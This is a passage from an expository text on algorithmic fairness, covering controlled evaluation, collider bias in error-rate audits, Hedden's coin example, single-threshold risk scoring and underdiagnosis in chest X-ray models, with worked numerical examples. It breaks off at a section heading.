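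The method that Pfohl and colleagues propose, controlled evaluation, asks whether a difference in one chosen variable explains a group's performance. The auditor picks a control variable V, which can be the features, the label or the score. Everyone in the population, including members of the group itself, then gets a weight proportional to the chance that a person with their value of V belongs to group a:

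w ∝ Pr(A = a | V)

With these weights, V has the same distribution in the whole population as it has in group a. The auditor calculates the predictor's performance on the weighted population, M_a, and subtracts it from the performance on the group:

T_a = performance in group a − M_a

If T_a differs from zero by more than sampling error, V does not fully explain the group's performance.

Suppose that family wealth has no effect on repayment at the invented bank, and that in both groups 80% of steady earners and 40% of other applicants repay. If 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have steady income, the groups differ by covariate shift, and the screen's true positive rate is 75% in group 0 and 57.1% in group 1.

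To test whether income explains group 1's lower rate, the auditor gives each steady earner a weight of 0.4, because 160 of the 400 steady earners belong to group 1. The other 400 applicants get a weight of 0.6. The weighted population contains 128 repayers with steady income and 96 without, so its true positive rate is 128/224, or 57.1%. That equals group 1's rate, and T is zero.

In the original example, where wealth matters and half of each group has steady income, every applicant gets the same weight, so the weighted true positive rate is the same as the population's, 70%. The rate in group 1 is 75%. T is 5 points, so income does not explain the difference.

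The next table gives the controls that should bring T to zero when the predictor is the best possible one for its inputs.

| Difference between groups | Predictor uses only the features | Predictor also uses group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features or score | Features or score |
| Label shift | Label | Score |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a combination | None of the three | Score |

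The score works as a control in the whole right-hand column because the best predictor with access to A satisfies sufficiency. Any remaining difference in performance comes from one group having more people at certain levels of risk. If the predictor uses only the features and the auditor controls for the features, a nonzero T means that people with the same features have different outcomes in different groups. The auditor can therefore test for covariate shift without knowing the graph.

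Controlling for the label does not change a comparison of true positive rates. Everyone with a positive label gets the same weight, so M_a is just the true positive rate of the whole population. An ordinary error-rate audit is therefore a controlled evaluation with the label as its control. In these graphs, the label is the right control only under label shift, and only for a predictor that does not use group membership.

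The weighting builds on Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, which deals with predictors that do worse in a new place. One of their models, trained in West Virginia, predicted employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. They reweight both populations to a shared mix of features with density proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the feature densities in the two places. This gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both places. Any difference in performance that remains on the shared mix must come from a change in how features relate to outcomes. Cai and colleagues list possible causes of such a change, including unrecorded factors, measurement error and changes in behaviour. The rest of the drop comes from differences in the features.

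When the comparison is between two groups instead of two states, a difference on the shared mix is a sign of the unseen causes that can make the label a collider. Pfohl and colleagues also tried this version and got largely similar results. Their weights can never exceed one before scaling, which is a practical advantage over the more obvious method of reweighting the group to match the population. That method divides by Pr(A = a | V), so a few people with unusual values of V can receive enormous weights.

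### What controlled evaluation can miss

A bad predictor can pass a controlled evaluation. In the covariate-shift version of the bank example, if the lender approved only applicants *without* steady income, controlling for income would still give a T of zero, because the rule performs equally badly for people with the same income in both groups. More realistically, a predictor may work poorly for certain kinds of people because the training data contained few of them. If most of those people belong to one group, that group will have more errors, and controlling for features will attribute the whole difference to the features.

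Controlling for the score has a similar weakness, since a poorly fitted predictor with serious fairness problems can satisfy sufficiency. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled results next to the ordinary ones for each group. They don't resolve how to separate errors due to poor fit from unavoidable errors, and leave that to future work.

The method also loses power when the features reveal group membership. If almost nobody outside group a has feature values like those of its members, Pr(A = a | X) is close to one for members and close to zero for everyone else. The weighted population is then nearly identical to the group, so T will be near zero in any of the graphs. Pfohl and colleagues call this subgroup separability. They simulated a version of it by combining covariate shift and outcome shift and setting the groups' average feature values four standard deviations apart,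 so that the feature alone identifies the right group about 98% of the time.

A result of zero is therefore weaker evidence than a nonzero one, because it could come from a good predictor and an innocent explanation, a bad predictor, or groups too different to compare.

### Simulations

For each graph, Pfohl and colleagues simulated 70,000 people, trained predictors on 50,000 of them and tested on the other 20,000. The predictors were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For predictors without access to group membership, controlling for the features explained the differences in performance only under covariate shift and in the separable case. Controlling for the label explained them only under label shift. T for the score was close to zero wherever the predictor satisfied sufficiency.

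Adding group membership improved the scores overall and within groups, except under covariate shift and in the separable case. But it often raised either the true positive rate or the true negative rate while lowering the other. An auditor who looked at only one of these rates might therefore conclude that the predictor had become worse for a group even though its score for that group had improved.

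These results confirm that the method behaves as the theory predicts when the graph is known and the predictors fit well. They don't show which graph describes a real dataset.

### Income and public insurance in California

For real data, Pfohl and colleagues used two prediction tasks from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which proposed replacements for the ageing Adult dataset. The income task is to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. The insurance task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance. It covers people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, to focus on low-income people who are not eligible for Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

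Pfohl and colleagues used census records from California and compared six racial and ethnic groups.

| Group | People in income task | Share earning over $50,000 | People in insurance task | Share with public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | 104,642 | 28.6% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | 41,090 | 50.7% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | 317,534 | 39.3% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | 20,734 | 32.3% |
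| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | 8,590 | 39.7% |
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | 236,842 | 29.9% |

Base rates differ widely in both tasks, but for different reasons. In the income task, feature differences explained more of the performance gaps between the groups and the population, and adding race and ethnicity to the predictor improved it only slightly. In the insurance task, feature differences generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

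The income data are thus closer to covariate shift. People with the same education, occupation, age and working hours have fairly similar chances of earning more than $50,000 in every group, and much of the difference in performance comes from differences in the groups' jobs, schooling and hours. The label is therefore mostly not a collider, but comparing error rates among people with the same label still does not remove the effect of those differences.

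In the insurance data, people with the same recorded features have different chances of coverage depending on their group, so something outside the data that affects coverage must vary between groups. It could be household circumstances. Medicaid, the main public programme for people with low incomes, generally bases eligibility on household income and size, while the task records a person's own income. Groups might also differ in how accurately they report their coverage, which would produce the same pattern through errors in the label. Pfohl and colleagues do not test these or any other explanations. In either case, the label is probably a collider, and error-rate gaps in the insurance task reflect both collider bias and ordinary differences in features.

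Differences in separability may explain part of the contrast. The features in the income task include place of birth, which can be a strong clue to whether someone is Asian or Hispanic. The insurance task includes citizenship, but its only information about birthplace is whether a person was born in the United States. If place of birth makes the groups easier to tell apart, controlling for features will seem to explain more in the income task whatever the true graph is. Rerunning the income test without place of birth would show how much this matters.

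The smallest group in the income task illustrates the problem of poor fit. The "Other" group, which combines Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, makes up less than 1% of the data. Its members had different outcomes from other people who received the same score from the predictor without race and ethnicity. Adding group membership should in theory have fixed this but did not, whereas training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the single model may have been suboptimal for this group because it was so small. The argument from the best possible predictor does not apply to such gaps, and a developer may be able to reduce them.

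The results may also not carry over to other places or definitions. Ding and colleagues found that violations of fairness criteria varied greatly from state to state and also varied with the income cutoff. In the original Adult data, from 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall but the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. A standard model trained on those data was right 85% of the time overall, 91.4% of the time for Black people and 92.7% for women. The model was probably more accurate for Black people and women because a smaller share of them earned more than $50,000, so predicting "below $50,000" was more often correct.

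### Recognising a collider from the pattern of disparities

Controlled evaluation tests one proposed explanation at a time. Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, instead compares the results of two tests to infer which causal graph produced a disparity. In this setting, a system ranks people, such as job applicants, and the auditor cannot see how it works. One test checks for any association between group membership and rank, and the other checks for an association among people with the same features.

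| Associated overall? | Associated given the features? | Ferrara's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Group membership has no influence |
| Yes | No | It influences rank through the features |
| Yes | Yes | It influences rank directly |
| No | Yes | Impossible |

For the second test, Ferrara and three co-authors developed a method that removes from both the ranking and group membership whatever the features can predict, then measures the association between what remains. To judge whether the result could be due to chance, they generated 1,000 artificial versions of group membership from the features alone and checked how often these produced an association at least as strong.

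The last row describes the sign of a collider, an association that appears only after the auditor holds something fixed. Ferrara's proof rules this out by assuming that the features influence the ranking, the ranking cannot influence the features, and nothing influences group membership. The features could be a collider between group and rank only if the ranking affected them, but they existed before the ranking. When the team tested the method on rankings they had built from the COMPAS and Adult data, this combination appeared only with one of the rival methods, which had also given erratic results in other tests.

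The third row is less secure. Suppose that an employer ranks applicants partly on how confident they seem in interviews, which nobody records. Confidence also improves school grades, and so does belonging to a group with better schools. The graph then contains the path

group → grades ← confidence → rank

Grades are a collider on this path. Among applicants with the same grades, those from the group with worse schools tend to be more confident and so rank higher. If grades also affect rank directly, the auditor will find an association between group membership and rank, both overall and given the features, and will conclude that the employer uses group membership. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the system has no information besides the recorded features and group membership. If the system is truly opaque, an auditor may not know whether this assumption holds.

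The thesis's own test on real data doesn't meet this assumption. It uses each dataset's outcome, such as income in the Adult data, as the ranking instead of an algorithm's output, and finds a direct influence of race. But those incomes weren't computed from the 12 recorded features, so an unrecorded cause of income that varies with race would produce the same result, as it does under outcome shift.

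Ferrara's tests hold the features fixed, whereas an error-rate audit holds the label fixed. The same reasoning applies, but the combination that was impossible for features is possible for labels, because a label can share causes with the prediction. For example, in the outcome-shift simulation above, the predictor selects 78.3% of each group, yet both error rates differ by more than 20 points. Equal shares predicted positive with unequal error rates therefore suggest that the label is a collider, while unequal shares with equal error rates suggest that the label blocks the path, as under label shift.

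Deliberately balancing approval rates can produce the same pattern as a collider, and a collider can be present without the pattern. When both the shares and the error rates differ, as they do for COMPAS, the cause could be covariate shift, presentation shift, direct use of group membership, or a collider combined with any of these. Controlling for the features can narrow the list if the predictor uses only those features. If the groups overlap enough to compare and outcomes differ between groups for people with the same features, covariate shift alone cannot explain the error gap.

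## Coins in two rooms: whether an accurate predictor with unequal error rates is unfair

An auditor who knows what produced an error-rate gap still has to decide whether the gap is unfair. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that it need not be, using an example of a predictor that seems clearly nondiscriminatory. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. Each coin is labeled with its bias, the true chance that it lands heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on a person's coin as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above one half.

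Hedden then supposes that the draws turn out as follows, and that the coins land heads exactly as often as their biases suggest.

| | Bias of coin | Prediction | Land heads | Land tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, 12 people | 0.75 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| Room A, 8 people | 0.125 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| Room B, 10 people | 0.6 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| Room B, 10 people | 0.4 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

The base rate is 50% in both rooms. The true positive rate is 90% in room A (9 of 10) and 60% in room B (6 of 10), and the false positive rates are 30% and 40%. The predictor is correct for 80% of the people in room A and 60% in room B. It also fails predictive parity, because 75% of the people it predicts will get heads in room A actually do, compared with 60% in room B.

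Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness from the literature, and this predictor violates ten of them. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which requires that, in every group, a fraction x of the people with risk score x are actually positive. Yet the predictor ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact about each coin, and makes better predictions than any alternative could.

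### A gap without a collider

In the loan screen, repayment was a collider because group membership influenced it through family wealth. The room, however, does not influence how a coin lands. A coin with a bias of 0.75 lands heads three times in four in either room, so the room adds no information about the flip for anyone who knows the bias. The rooms differ only in their coins, because the draw happened to put the more predictable ones in room A. The path is room ↔ bias → prediction, which does not include the flip. This is the same path as under covariate shift, except that the luck of the draw replaces unseen factors.

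A small change to the example would create a collider. Suppose both rooms have ten coins with a bias of 0.6 and ten with a bias of 0.4, but a hidden magnet in room B raises every coin's chance of heads by 20 percentage points. The predictor still reads the printed numbers and predicts heads for half the coins in each room. Its true positive rate is 60% in room A and 57.1% (8 of 14) in room B, and its false positive rate is 40% in room A and 33.3% (2 of 6) in room B. The whole gap in both rates is collider bias, because the room and the coin now both influence the flip.

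The magnet also breaks calibration, because coins marked 0.6 land heads 80% of the time in room B. Calibration, the only criterion that survives Hedden's argument, can therefore be used to distinguish this case from the one without the magnet, although error rates differ between the rooms in both.

An auditor with data on only Hedden's 40 people could not easily tell whether there was a collider. No coin in one room has the same bias as a coin in the other, so the auditor could not compare people with equal coins across rooms, and a controlled evaluation would find no unexplained difference whether or not one existed. We know there is no collider only because Hedden describes how the coins work.

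### One threshold, different spreads of risk

The error rates of an accurate predictor follow from two things, the threshold and the distribution of risk in the group. If r is each person's true risk, the expected counts give

false positive rate = sum of (1 − r) over people above the threshold / sum of (1 − r) over everyone

For room A, the false positive rate is (12 × 0.25) / (12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.875) = 3/10. Replacing 1 − r with r gives the true positive rate. The threshold treats two people with the same risk alike, but both rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it. Most people in room A are clear cases, while everyone in room B is close to the threshold, so the same threshold makes more mistakes in room B.

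This is infra-marginality, the problem that affected default rates among approved borrowers. If a decision maker holds one group to a stricter standard, the difference appears at the margin, where a person's risk is just high enough to change the decision. Error rates also average over people whose risk is above or below that margin.

Equalizing the error rates would help nobody in room B, because the predictor is already as accurate there as the coins allow. The most accurate way to match the rooms is to make room A's predictions worse by predicting heads for a random 63% of the people with 0.75 coins and a random 30% of those with 0.125 coins. This lowers accuracy in room A from 80% to 60%.

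*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defends a single threshold for real decisions. If detaining a defendant does society harm c and preventing a violent crime brings benefit b, detention is worthwhile when the defendant's risk is at least c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should therefore use a threshold of 25%. If the harm and benefit are the same for everyone, departing from this threshold means detaining people whose risk is too low to justify it or releasing people whose risk is high enough to justify detention.

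To see what this means in practice, they estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence from ProPublica's Broward County data. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest, and the two distributions of estimated risk differed considerably. A single threshold of 25% therefore produced a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The least costly way to equalize the rates was to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, which would widen the gap and contradicts its own remark that white defendants would face the stricter standard.)

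Under those thresholds, a white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail while a Black defendant with a 30% risk went free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, since people who commit violent crimes usually know their victims, so the harm from releasing high-risk Black defendants would fall mostly on Black communities.

Their results also weaken the argument from Hardt and colleagues that equalized odds encourages developers to collect better data. The model ranked Black defendants by risk slightly better than white defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, so the higher false positive rate did not reflect poorer information. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people into ever larger groups and giving everyone in a group its average score. The false positive rate fell as the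 scores got worse, but it matched the white rate only when the AUC was down to 0.57, barely better than guessing. By then, which Black defendants were above the threshold depended more on luck than on risk.

The case for one threshold depends on the assumption that a given error does the same harm whoever the defendant is. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants may do more harm to society, which could justify different thresholds. The risk estimates also come from arrests, which can differ from offences, although the two chose violent crime partly because its records are probably less biased.

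### What the coins prove

Hedden needs only one counterexample, because a single perfectly fair predictor with unequal error rates would show that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. The base rates in the example are equal, so the conflict between fairness criteria here cannot come from unequal base rates, which is a common explanation for it.

One objection is that predictions about coins cannot be unfair because they have no consequences. Hedden replies that this concedes that the predictor is fair. If unfairness enters only when someone acts on a prediction, then the standard of fairness applies to the decision rather than to the prediction. He adds that the example could include payoffs that depend on the prediction and the flip without anyone faring worse because of their room.

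Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that the argument is correct for coins but deny that it applies to most machine learning. As Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of *People are not coins*, someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times. But a model that predicts whether a person will repay a loan has to rely on data about other people. Statistical criteria might still be necessary for such predictions.

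This reply does not seem to apply to a second version of Hedden's example. He takes any predictor of human behaviour whose scores are accurate probabilities, including one that learned from data on thousands of other people, and assigns the people it scores to two rooms at random. Error rates can again differ between the rooms. Judging people by data on others may be unfair, but it cannot be unfair to the people in one room because of which room they are in.

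A better reply is that rooms are the wrong kind of group. Race affects what happens to people and has been a basis of oppression, while people are assigned to rooms at random. Someone could hold that fairness requires equal error rates only between groups like races, and no example about rooms can refute that narrower principle. Hedden concedes the differences and says he rejects only the general requirement. The case against the narrower one has to rest on examples such as Broward County, where the assumptions about costs and records are open to dispute.

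Hedden keeps calibration as a criterion, which he thinks is probably necessary for fairness but not sufficient. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores applicants only by postcode and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

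Calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time, so a calibrated score would have to take sex into account. In Hedden's version, the coins are unmarked and all have a bias of 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B, so the room is the only information a predictor can use. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden would drop the requirement of blindness.

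That choice matters for the invented bank, whose best score from income alone is not calibrated. Hedden's argument shows that the bank's unequal error rates do not make it unfair, but its score is probably still unfair by his remaining criterion. Adding group membership would fix the calibration but leave the 8.3-point gap.

A condition weaker than calibration can still conflict with equalized odds. One such condition, base rate tracking, requires only that the difference between groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that base rate tracking conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a different weakening of calibration, called spanning, that is compatible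 with equalized odds.

### Error rates as an unreliable measure of procedure

Causal graphs suggest a more general objection, that error rates are a poor measure of either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when a person's group influences how a decision maker treats them. Disparate impact occurs when a practice burdens one group more than another without adequate justification.

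Error rates do not measure how many people in each group a practice burdens, although people usually justify comparing them by citing a concern about impact. The invented bank refuses 200 people in each group, and its error rates still differ. Error rates depend on the paths that connect group and prediction, so they are closer to a measure of treatment. But they measure treatment unreliably, because holding the label fixed changes which of those paths are open, and the bank could equalize its error rates by discriminating.

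An auditor interested in treatment could instead examine the association between group and prediction without conditioning on the outcome. Which association to examine depends on why disparate treatment is wrong. If it is wrong because it uses race itself, the auditor should compare people with the same prior convictions. If it is wrong for race to affect a person's prospects by any route, including heavier policing, that comparison would hide part of the wrong.

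The Brier score is a more direct way to check whether scores are less accurate for one group. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, so lower is better. The bank's income-based scores have a Brier score of 0.21 in both groups. For Hedden's coins, it is 0.16 in room A and 0.24 in room B. Equal Brier scores cannot be a general requirement of fairness, for the same reason that equal error rates cannot.

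### Changing what counts as an error

A defender of equalized odds can accept the conclusion about the coins and revise the criterion. The idea behind the criterion is that a procedure should give people what they qualify for. It seems unfair if innocent defendants in one group face a higher risk of conviction than innocent defendants in another, even if the court was equally confident about everyone it convicted.

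On this view, the standard version wrongly judges people's qualifications by what they do later. A defendant qualifies for release by posing a low risk when the judge decides, and a low-risk defendant may still reoffend. In other cases, such as a verdict of guilt, the relevant fact is whether the person committed the crime. Under the revised criterion, people who qualify at the time of the decision should have the same chance of a correct classification in every group, and so should people who do not qualify.

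Hedden's predictor satisfies this version. If a heads coin is one with a bias above one half, the predictor classifies all 40 coins correctly, and both error rates are zero in both rooms. A judge who knew every defendant's true risk and applied one threshold would also make no errors, so infra-marginality alone could no longer create a gap. Gaps would arise when the available evidence misleads the judge more often about one group, which seems a plausible kind of unfairness. For example, a shortage of legitimate work can make a low-risk defendant look risky on paper, and marginalized groups are more likely to face one.

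However, the revision does not remove collider bias. Suppose an applicant to the invented bank qualifies if their chance of repaying, given both income and family wealth, is at least one half. Everyone with steady income, family wealth or both then qualifies, which is 350 people in group 0 and 250 in group 1. The screen approves 200 people in each group, all of them qualified, so it approves 57.1% of qualified applicants in group 0 and 80% in group 1. The gap is 22.9 points, compared with 8.3 under the standard version. Income and family wealth both determine who qualifies, so qualification is a collider, just as repayment was.

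The defender could accept this result. Group 0 has 150 qualified applicants whom the bank refuses because it cannot see their wealth, and group 1 has only 50. These applicants can reasonably complain about the bank's data, but not that the bank used their group against them. The revised criterion also loses the practical advantage that made equalized odds attractive to auditors, because applying it requires knowing each person's true risk. It still normally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ.

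### Counterfactual fairness conflicts with both comparisons

Counterfactual fairness is another definition of fair treatment. In *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023), the philosopher Fabian Beigang argues that any counterfactually fair predictor violates both equalized odds and predictive parity in realistic circumstances.

The loan screen, for example, is counterfactually fair because changing an applicant's group would not change their income or the screen's decision, yet it fails both of the other criteria.

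Both failures occur because group membership influences the label by a route that the prediction does not reflect. This influence makes the label a collider, so the error rates differ, and it also means that people with the same prediction have different outcomes in different groups. The argument must exclude predictors that give everyone the same answer and exact cancellations between paths.

Beigang concludes that we have to give up at least one plausible assumption about fairness. Someone who agrees with Hedden about error rates can drop equalized odds without giving up anything else. Predictive parity is harder to drop for anyone who values calibration, because both rest on the idea that a prediction should mean the same thing in every group. Hedden prefers calibration to blindness, which suggests that he would reject counterfactual fairness in a case like the bank's.

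Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), explores two other responses. One relaxes counterfactual fairness into a criterion called causal relevance fairness, which Beigang considers closer to philosophical theories of discrimination. The other keeps equalized odds and predictive parity but applies them after matching members of the two groups.

One could also deny that a single statistical criterion suits every situation, because whether the criteria conflict depends on the causal graph. For example, Anthis and Veitch showed that under selection on the label, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies equalized odds, so an auditor in that setting would not have to choose between the two.

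### Evidence of discrimination and harm

Two claims in this dispute need separate arguments: that an error-rate gap is not evidence that the predictor discriminates, and that the gap does no harm.

Hedden allows that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness. How strong that evidence is depends on what else we know, including how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. Fleisher builds a general account on this idea in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. He argues that statistical criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that passing or failing one counts as evidence only given suitable background knowledge about the system and its task.

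A gap in error rates is evidence of discrimination to the extent that it would be more likely if the predictor discriminated than if it did not. A gap is likely either way when groups have different distributions of risk, so finding one should change an auditor's mind very little. An auditor with trustworthy risk estimates can learn more by calculating the gap that a single threshold would produce and checking whether the observed gap differs. In Hedden's example, a single threshold accounts for the whole gap. If the false positive rate in room B had been 60% instead of 40%, something else would have to explain the extra 20 percentage points.

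The second claim is much less plausible. Suppose the purpose is to detain only people whose coins land heads, and everyone the predictor expects to get heads has to stay in the room for an extra hour. Of the people who get tails, three in ten lose the hour in room A and four in ten in room B. Nobody loses it because of their room, but the burden on the people in room B is real. The burden would be heavier in ProPublica's data. If judges had detained every defendant with a higher-risk score, then among defendants who went on to have no new arrest, they would have jailed 44.9% of those who were Black and 23.5% of those who were white. Their detentions would be just as long whichever causal path produced that difference.

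Some philosophers regard such a difference as unfair in itself. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, hold that a decision rule is unfair when it gives unequal statistical prospects to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If only future offending justifies detention, two defendants who would not offend should have the same chance of going free, and a difference in that chance between their groups violates the principle whether or not a collider is involved. But if a defendant's risk at the time of the decision justifies detention, the relevant comparison is between people with equal risk, and a single threshold on an accurate prediction treats them equally. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what justifies the decision.

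Error rates can mislead even someone who cares only about harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws in a way that mostly affects Black people, and that courts release the new defendants because their risk of violence is low. With invented numbers, suppose that courts had detained 40 of the 100 Black defendants who would not have reoffended. If the new policy adds 100 low-risk defendants who would not have reoffended either, the false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, even though the same 40 people are in jail and another 100 have an arrest on their record.

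Error rates can also be equal when injustice has affected people's qualifications. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalized odds is liable to miss unfairness when protected attributes cause those qualifications. If a group's members repay less often because discrimination kept their families poor, a lender could have equal error rates and still pass the disadvantage on.

Researchers disagree about whether the predictor is the right place to correct such harms. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) argue that a prediction model as such cannot be the reason for unfairness, which comes from how people use the model in a particular context. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues instead that models themselves are subject to a standard of "predictive justice", distinct from the justice of the decisions people make with them.

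Hedden compares the problem to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but burden poor drivers more. A government could exempt poor drivers, but it would usually do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate risk score and change the threshold for detention, or a legislature could address the causes of crime. He accepts that such measures are often politically impossible, and that the people who design predictors rarely have the power to adopt them. He thinks that in such cases there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a predictor even though it is fair.

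## Chest X-rays: when comparing within the label is the right control

In most of the cases so far, comparing people with the same label created a gap or distorted one. Medical diagnosis can be different because the label causes the features the model uses. A steady income helps a borrower repay, whereas pneumonia causes the shadow on the X-ray.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) give a test for the direction of causation between image and label. The image causes the label if digitally editing the image before the label existed could have changed the label. Such an edit would not change a laboratory result, so for a disease that a laboratory confirms, causation runs from disease to image.

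If groups differ only in how common the disease is, the graph is

A ↔ disease → image → Ŷ

This is the graph that Pfohl and colleagues call label shift, in which comparing people with the same disease status blocks the path.

### Unequal prevalence, equal error rates

In an invented example, a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients from each of two groups. Pneumonia affects 10% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. In both groups, 60% of patients with pneumonia have a clear shadow on the X-ray, 30% have a faint one and 10% have none. Among patients without pneumonia in either group, 5% have a clear shadow, 15% have a faint one and 80% have none.

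| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, clear shadow | 60 | 45 |
| Group 0, faint shadow | 30 | 135 |
| Group 0, no shadow | 10 | 720 |
| Group 1, clear shadow | 240 | 30 |
| Group 1, faint shadow | 120 | 90 |
| Group 1, no shadow | 40 | 480 |

A model that uses only the shadow flags a patient if pneumonia is more likely than not. Across both groups, 80% of patients with a clear shadow have pneumonia, compared with 40% of patients with a faint shadow, so the model flags only those with a clear shadow. In both groups, its true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 5%.

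Other comparisons would make this model look biased. It flags 10.5% of group 0 and 27% of group 1, and its flags are correct 57% of the time in group 0 and 89% in group 1. Both differences arise because pneumonia is more common in group 1.

### When the image reveals the group

A chest X-ray model can infer a patient's race and sex from the image, even when it isn't given them. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to identify a patient's group from the image. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.95 for race (White or non-White) and at least 0.98 for sex. On photographs of the retina, it was only 0.64 for sex.

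Suppose the invented hospital's images also reveal the group. By Bayes' rule, the best score for a patient is then

odds of pneumonia = (frequency of the sign with pneumonia / frequency without) × odds of pneumonia in the group

A faint shadow is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The odds of pneumonia are 1/9 in group 0 and 2/3 in group 1, so a patient with a faint shadow has an 18% chance of pneumonia in group 0 and a 57% chance in group 1. The model now also flags faint shadows in group 1. Its accuracy rises from 86.3% to 87.8%, but the two groups no longer have the same error rates.

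| What the model uses | True positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | False positive rate, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 60%, 60% | 5%, 5% |
| Shadow and the group it infers | 60%, 90% | 5%, 20% |

Neither the disease nor the image quality differs between the groups, and no collider is involved. The second model misses 40% of pneumonia cases in group 0 and 10% in group 1 because it has learned that pneumonia is rarer in group 0.

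In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) analyse this situation with a graph in which pneumonia and sex both affect the X-ray. They assume that pneumonia leaves signs that do not depend on sex and that a model could isolate. A model that predicts from those signs alone satisfies equalized odds, but the most accurate model generally does not. Equal error rates are therefore a reasonable requirement here, and a gap suggests that the model is using something besides the signs of disease. The assumption does not hold for every diagnosis. They note, for example, that heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

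### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

The best-known audit of this kind is by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on each of three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined. Each network predicted labels for a list of diseases and a "no finding" label, which means that none of the listed diseases is present.

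The underdiagnosis rate here is the share of patients with a recorded disease for whom the model predicts "no finding". Because "no finding" is the positive label, this is a false positive rate, although a doctor would call these patients missed cases. The model used the same threshold for all patients.

| Dataset | Hospital | Images | Most underdiagnosed sex | Most underdiagnosed age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
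| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | Women | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,648 | Women | 20 to 40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | | 707,626 | Women | Under 20 |

Only MIMIC-CXR included patients' race and insurance. In that dataset, the models underdiagnosed Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid more often than others. The underdiagnosis rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two such groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. The exception in the NIH data may be partly due to small numbers, and that hospital also admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying.

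The gaps have persisted in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images and text together and found that underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the model wrongly reported disease in fewer of their healthy patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this pattern is consistent only with selective underdiagnosis, since a noisier model would make more errors of both kinds. The pattern does count against noise, but it also appears in the invented hospital, where the second model misses more pneumonia in group 0 and raises fewer false alarms there. A model that infers a lower rate of disease from the image would do both.

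The "no finding" label also combines many illnesses, and some are harder to see than others. The ill patients whom the models missed were more likely than ill patients overall to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. Suppose a hypothetical model misses 40% of lesions and 10% of fluid cases in every group. If lesions make up a fifth of illness in one group and half in another, and fluid cases make up the rest, the underdiagnosis rates are 16% and 25%. Holding "no finding" fixed does not block the path from group to image through the type of illness, so an auditor would have to compare patients with the same disease.

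### The 2022 exchange

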